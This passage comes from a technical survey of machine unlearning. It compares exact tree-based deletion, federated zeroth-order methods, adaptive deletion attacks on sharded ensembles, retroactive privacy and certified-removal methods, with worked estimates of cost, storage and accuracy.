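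Retraining also raises a problem that ordinary datasets don't, because a new policy may recommend products that the later users never saw, and their recorded reactions don't show how they would have responded. The theory avoids this by treating a user's data as a list of responses to every possible sequence of actions, but a real operator would have only the responses to the one sequence that took place. The guarantees are also limited to problems small enough to keep a separate count for each state and action.

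### Federated training without gradients

*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2021 coupling rather than the tree, and reports measured running times. Zeroth-order optimization estimates the slope of the loss by evaluating it at two nearby models, which saves the memory that computing gradients would need. The devices share a fixed set of random directions, so each uploads about 4,000 numbers per round, regardless of the model's size.

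They give two training methods, each with a deletion procedure that is exact for both the model and the saved state. One uses only random sampling and restarts from the first step that used the deleted data. The other adds Gaussian noise to the gradient estimates, then tests and reflects them as in the 2021 method. Its bound on the probability of retraining also grows like √T. In their standard setting for image data, with 3,000 local steps and a tenth of the devices active in each round, the bound is about 7ρ for a deletion at the end of training.

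Compared with retraining after each request, the two methods saved the following amounts of time over a stream of deletions:

| Task | Sampling only | Sampling and noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 2.2% | 12.4% |
| TOFU, a language-model unlearning benchmark (3 billion parameters) | 22.5% | 56.1% |

The small saving from sampling alone on CIFAR-10 is expected, because an average image enters about 19 batches during a full run, so training has almost always used the image being deleted. The CIFAR-10 models were only around 20% accurate on ten classes before any deletions, so these timings are weak evidence of how long deletion would take for a useful image classifier.

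The image experiments used noise of 0.1 or 0.2, whereas the formula behind the stability guarantee gives at least 3.1 for the same settings. The deletions are still exact, but the bound of 7ρ doesn't apply to them. Yin and colleagues also measured how noise affects accuracy on TOFU. For the larger model on one of the three data splits, the score for overlap with the reference answers was 48.8 without noise, 48.7 at a noise level of 10 and 46.6 at 20.

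## How to judge the guarantee: repeated requests, saved data and certified removal

The exactness result for the tree covers a single deletion. In practice, an operator receives many deletion requests, and new data arrive between them. Ullah and Arora extend the tree to such streams with two methods, one exact and one weak, which differ mainly in how they handle insertions.

### Streams of insertions and deletions

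The exact method handles an insertion much like a deletion. It puts the new point in a randomly chosen leaf and moves the point that was there to a new leaf at the end. This keeps the order uniformly random but changes the sums above the chosen leaf, so the operator has to run the usual tests, which can trigger retraining. Theorem 8 limits the number of retrainings to about ρR for R requests of both kinds, up to logarithmic factors.

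Ullah and Arora consider this excessive, because people can demand that a model look as if their data had never been there, but nobody needs it to look as if a new point had been there from the start. Their alternative method needs less computation. It keeps the data in order of arrival and adds each new point at the end, which takes a constant number of gradients and never triggers retraining. By Theorem 6, the method retrains at most about ρV times, where V counts only deletions. However, it satisfies only weak unlearning, which covers the model but not the saved data.

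With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 insertions and 100 deletions, the exact method retrains about 101 times and the weak method about once, ignoring logarithmic factors. An operator who added new points at the end and retrained in a fresh random order after each deletion would retrain 100 times. So the exact method saves little when insertions far outnumber deletions.

The weak method does not protect the saved data, because their order can reveal a deletion. Suppose eight points arrive in the order z₁ to z₈ and someone deletes z₃. The last point fills the gap, which gives z₁, z₂, z₈, z₄, z₅, z₆, z₇. Anyone who sees this order and knows when people joined can tell that the third person has left. Ullah and Arora therefore require the operator to hide the order.

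The order also affects the model, since training passes over the data only once. After the deletion, the model is distributed as if it had been trained in the new order, whereas retraining in order of arrival would use z₁, z₂, z₄ and so on. The two distributions agree on average if the order of arrival is random, as it is under Ullah and Arora's assumption that the points are independent draws from one source. But their definition of weak unlearning has to hold for every dataset, and it can fail for a fixed dataset in a fixed order. An operator whose users change over time shouldn't rely on the assumption of a single source.

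Both methods also need a different noise setting, because nobody knows in advance how large the tree will grow. Ullah and Arora give ρ/2 of the stability budget to the leaves, ρ/4 to the level above, and so on, so that the total stays below ρ at any height. However, the noise then has to double at each level. The noise in a block of n points is of order nB/ρ, so the average gradient has noise of order B/ρ however large the dataset becomes. This contradicts the accuracy claims in both theorems. Making the share of level h proportional to 1/(h + 1)², which shrinks more slowly, would fix the problem, because the total would still be finite and the noise would grow only like log² n.

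### Deletions that depend on the published model

All these results assume oblivious requests, meaning that people request deletions without regard to the algorithm's random choices or published models. In practice, people may request deletion because of what they learned from a published model.

The earlier two-coin example shows why this matters for coupling. To reuse a toss of coin P for coin Q, the operator keeps tails with probability 0.8. If a request arrives only when the old toss was tails, the new result is heads with probability 0.2, whereas a fresh toss of Q would give heads with probability 0.6. The tree has the same weakness, because the published models depend on the noisy values that the tests reuse.

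Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) demonstrate such a failure for SISA in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. SISA splits the data at random into shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. Deleting a point requires retraining only the models whose shards contained it. The deletion is exact when requests are oblivious.

Their theoretical example has two copies of every data point and three shards. Each model correctly labels only the points in its own shard, so the vote is right only when the two copies are in different shards, as they are for about two thirds of the points. Someone then deletes every point that the vote labels correctly. Both copies of each remaining point are in the same shard, so the updated ensemble labels all of them wrongly. Retraining would split the remaining data afresh and again label about two thirds of it correctly.

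Gupta and colleagues also attacked neural networks trained with SISA on three image datasets. They guessed each point's shard from which model was most confident about its label, then deleted the points they guessed were in one half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others more often than the 50% expected under retraining.

Gupta and colleagues propose publishing only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, rather than the data. Any guarantee for oblivious requests then also holds for adaptive ones, though it is somewhat weaker. For an ensemble, the operator can publish noisy votes, but has to retrain everything once the predictions have used up the privacy budget. The researchers concede that the constants rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings. In their experiments, adding modest noise to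 the training gradients stopped the attack, though a better attack might still succeed.

The remedy is hard to apply to the tree. The loss in the guarantee includes a term of order ε²m, where m is the number of independent random draws. A tree for a million points has a million noisy values, so ε would have to be well below 0.001 to keep this term small. The published model is also computed directly from those values, so it would need further noise to be private in this sense.

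### When retraining itself reveals a deleted record

In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue that even perfect retraining can fail to protect a deleted record, because adaptive requests can leave traces of it in the remaining data.

In their example, the "model" is the sum of the records. Two possible datasets are {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, and {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. The first dataset shrinks to {2} and the second to {−2}. Someone who sees only the new sum, and knows how people react, can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, even though the operator retrained perfectly in both cases.

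Chourasia and Shah extend this to streams in which each request changes one record. When a record is deleted by the tenth request, their construction lets an observer identify it from the next release alone with at least 99% probability. They exclude attacks that compare releases from before and after a deletion, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover what was already public.

This objection applies to exact unlearning of the whole saved state, since that guarantees only what retraining does. To prevent the leak, a method must also limit what its models reveal about the records that remain. Chourasia and Shah prove that such privacy is necessary. They also prove that differential privacy is sufficient when combined with their own deletion guarantee for oblivious requests. The bound on this leak grows with the number of earlier releases that requesters have seen. The tree's noise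 provides some of this protection, whereas Chourasia and Shah's example publishes exact sums.

### What the saved data can reveal

Chourasia and Shah also object to guarantees that cover only the published model. The operator's cached computations may still contain information about a deleted record, and later models can reveal it bit by bit. Chourasia and Shah prove that for every ε > 0, some method satisfies the usual approximate guarantee at each release but eventually reveals the deleted record in full.

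The same can happen under weak unlearning, even when the distributions are identical. Suppose training publishes a random bit, and the operator secretly keeps one bit b of a deleted record. After the deletion, the operator publishes a fair coin toss. After the next request, the operator publishes the same toss again, reversed if b = 1. Each release on its own is a fair coin toss, as it would be under retraining, but the two together reveal b.

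Exact unlearning of the whole saved state rules this out for oblivious requests, because the guarantee also covers everything the operator later computes from that state. The objection applies in principle to Ullah and Arora's weak method, but the saved state keeps only a deleted point's effect on the order, not its contents, because the tests still correct the sums and noisy values.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, treat unlearning as data maintenance rather than privacy. They cite Cohen and colleagues, who showed that an algorithm can perform a certain task privately as long as nobody deletes anything, but that once it has to imitate retraining, a few deletions let an attacker reconstruct almost all of the remaining data.

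Ullah and Arora therefore impose two requirements. Retroactivity means that if two histories leave the same data from some time on, all later answers have the same joint distribution. Privacy means that changing one insertion or deletion barely affects the distribution of the whole sequence of answers. The bit example fails retroactivity because its releases match retraining individually but not jointly.

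For linear statistics such as counts, Kaplan and colleagues show that the tree mechanism satisfies both requirements with no asymptotic increase in error over privacy alone. This result doesn't carry over directly to training, because their algorithm adds noise to a statistic of the current data, whereas each gradient in training also depends on earlier noisy answers. Retroactivity can also increase error. For counting distinct items, private algorithms can have low error on easy inputs, but an algorithm that is also retroactive must have a large error even if nobody deletes anything.

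### How much the tree stores

Ullah and Arora count only queries and ignore memory. Their tree has about 2n nodes. Each node stores a sum and a noisy value, and each of the n leaves also stores a model. Each of these items has d numbers, so the total is about 5nd. For a million points and d = 100, that is 4 GB in 64-bit numbers, excluding the data. Only one block receives noise at each step, so an implementation that omits the unused entries would need about 3.2 GB.

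Storage is manageable for a small model but grows with both n and d. The logistic regression model for MNIST, with 60,000 images and 7,840 parameters, would need about 19 GB. A model with a million parameters and a million training points would need 40 TB.

### Certified removal

Certified removal relaxes the requirement itself. In its usual two-sided form, every event E that concerns the model must satisfy

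P[U(A(S), z) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S without z) ∈ E] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event that has probability 10% under retraining can have at most about 11% after the deletion. With ε = δ = 0, the definition reduces to weak unlearning.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, along with a method based on Newton's method. Let w* be the model that minimizes the total loss. The gradients of all points at w* sum to zero, so without z the remaining gradients sum to −∇ℓ(w*; z). One Newton step on the remaining data therefore gives

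w′ = w* + H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*; z),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss. For a quadratic loss, w′ is exactly the new minimum. For other losses there is a small error, which random noise has to hide. The Hessian has d² entries, so the step becomes impractical for large models.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi's 2020 method avoids the Hessian. It runs gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the old model, and adds noise before publication. Because the old model is close to the new minimum, this takes fewer steps than training from scratch. In their comparison, Chourasia and Shah distinguish two versions of the method, and the one that saves more computation has to keep a secret state.

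In 2021, Sekhari and colleagues studied what they call a method's deletion capacity, the number of points it can delete before the error exceeds a set limit. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) gives improved error rates from which one can estimate this capacity. With a million points, d = 100, ε = 1, δ = 0 and all constants set to one, the Newton step allows about 30,000 deletions at a deletion penalty of about 0.01. Differentially private training, which hides all possible deletions in advance, allows about 1,000.

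### Newer gradient methods

*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the gradient approach to small batches. The method adds noise at every training step and, after a deletion, continues training on the updated data for a set number of passes. For strongly convex losses, the difference from retraining shrinks geometrically with each step. In the paper's experiments, the method achieved similar accuracy and privacy to earlier gradient-based methods with 2% of their gradient computations when it used small batches, and 10% when it used full batches.

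These methods use the deleted points mainly to decide how much noise to add. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, also use their gradients to guide the update. If f is the fraction of data to delete, x a random remaining point and y a random deleted point, each step at the model w uses

∇ℓ(w; x) − ∇ℓ(w*; x) − (f/(1 − f)) · ∇ℓ(w*; y).

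At w*, the gradients of the remaining and deleted data cancel on average, so the last two terms together have mean zero and don't bias the step. They remove most of the step's random variation while w is close to w*. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm adds noise once.

The method needs on the order of f²/e steps to reach an excess error e, ignoring other factors. Retraining needs 1/e and the best earlier gradient method needs f²/e², so the new method keeps its advantage over retraining at low error. In a logistic regression experiment on handwritten digits with f = 0.001, its excess error was almost a hundred times smaller than that of competing certified and retraining methods given the same amount of computation. But Van Waerebeke and colleagues set the noise from measured sensitivity rather than the worst-case bound in their proof. The theory also requires strong convexity and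 assumes that the method starts from the exact minimum w*.

### Whether a looser guarantee can improve accuracy

Regehr and colleagues ask how accurate any certified-removal method can be, regardless of computation or storage. For smooth, strongly convex losses and up to m deletions, the lowest achievable excess population risk is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

up to a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. Retraining gives 1/n + (m/n)². The second term arises because the result allows for the worst possible choice of deletions, which can leave the remaining data unrepresentative. It exceeds the first only when m is larger than about √n.

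Retraining is thus already optimal in accuracy, up to that factor, unless ε is on the order of d or larger. With d = 100, setting ε = 1 reduces the second term by only 2%. Setting ε = 100 reduces it by 86%, but provides very little guarantee, since it lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 10⁴³. Allowing a small δ doesn't help.

This result concerns accuracy, not computation. The optimal algorithm of Regehr and colleagues has access to the full dataset and makes at least one pass over it, and they leave open what is possible with limited storage or computation. For losses of this kind, then, the reason to accept a moderate ε instead of exactness would be to save computation or memory.

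### What can be compared

Ullah and Arora call the certified-removal results "incomparable" to their own because those results use an approximate notion of unlearning. The certified-removal error bounds depend on ε, which limits the difference from retraining, while Ullah and Arora's depend on ρ, which controls how often the operator has to retrain. Readers can still compare the practical properties.

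| Method | Guarantee | Computation per deletion | Saved besides the data | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Exact, for model and saved data | Random: usually two gradients, sometimes up to full retraining | About 5nd numbers | Convex and Lipschitz |
| Newton step | Approximate, for the model | Fixed: one d × d linear system | Model and Hessian | Strongly convex, with a smoothly varying Hessian |
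| Gradient descent, then noise | Approximate, for the model | Fixed number of steps | Model, in one version without its noise | Convex and smooth, with regularization |
| Noisy SGD | Approximate, for the model | Fixed number of passes | Published model | Convex and smooth |
| Variance-reduced steps | Approximate, for the model | Fixed number of steps | Exact minimum w* | Strongly convex and smooth |

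The last column refers to the proofs of accuracy or approximate removal. The tree's exactness doesn't depend on convexity.

A fixed running time makes it easier to plan for legal deadlines, but it isn't necessarily shorter. One pass of noisy SGD over a million points takes a million gradients, as many as training the tree from scratch. With a 1% chance of retraining, a deletion on the tree takes about 5,000 gradients on average. But the models may differ in accuracy, because noisy SGD can make many passes during training and the tree makes only one.

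Certified removal has an advantage when requests are adaptive. Gupta and colleagues point out that methods remain valid if they draw their noise only after the request, as the Newton-step methods and some of the gradient methods do. The tree depends on noise from training, so this doesn't apply to it.

The tree's noise can also be expressed in terms of ε. With a million points and σ = 800B, the chance of retraining is about 1%, and swapping one point changes at most 21 noisy values by at most 2B each. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, the models satisfy certified removal for one deletion with ε ≈ 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁶, even if the operator runs no tests and leaves the noisy values unchanged. After 100 ignored deletions, the bound on ε is almost 6, and the deleted points are still in the saved data. If the operator runs the tests and corrects the sums, the difference from retraining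 stays at zero for any number of oblivious requests.
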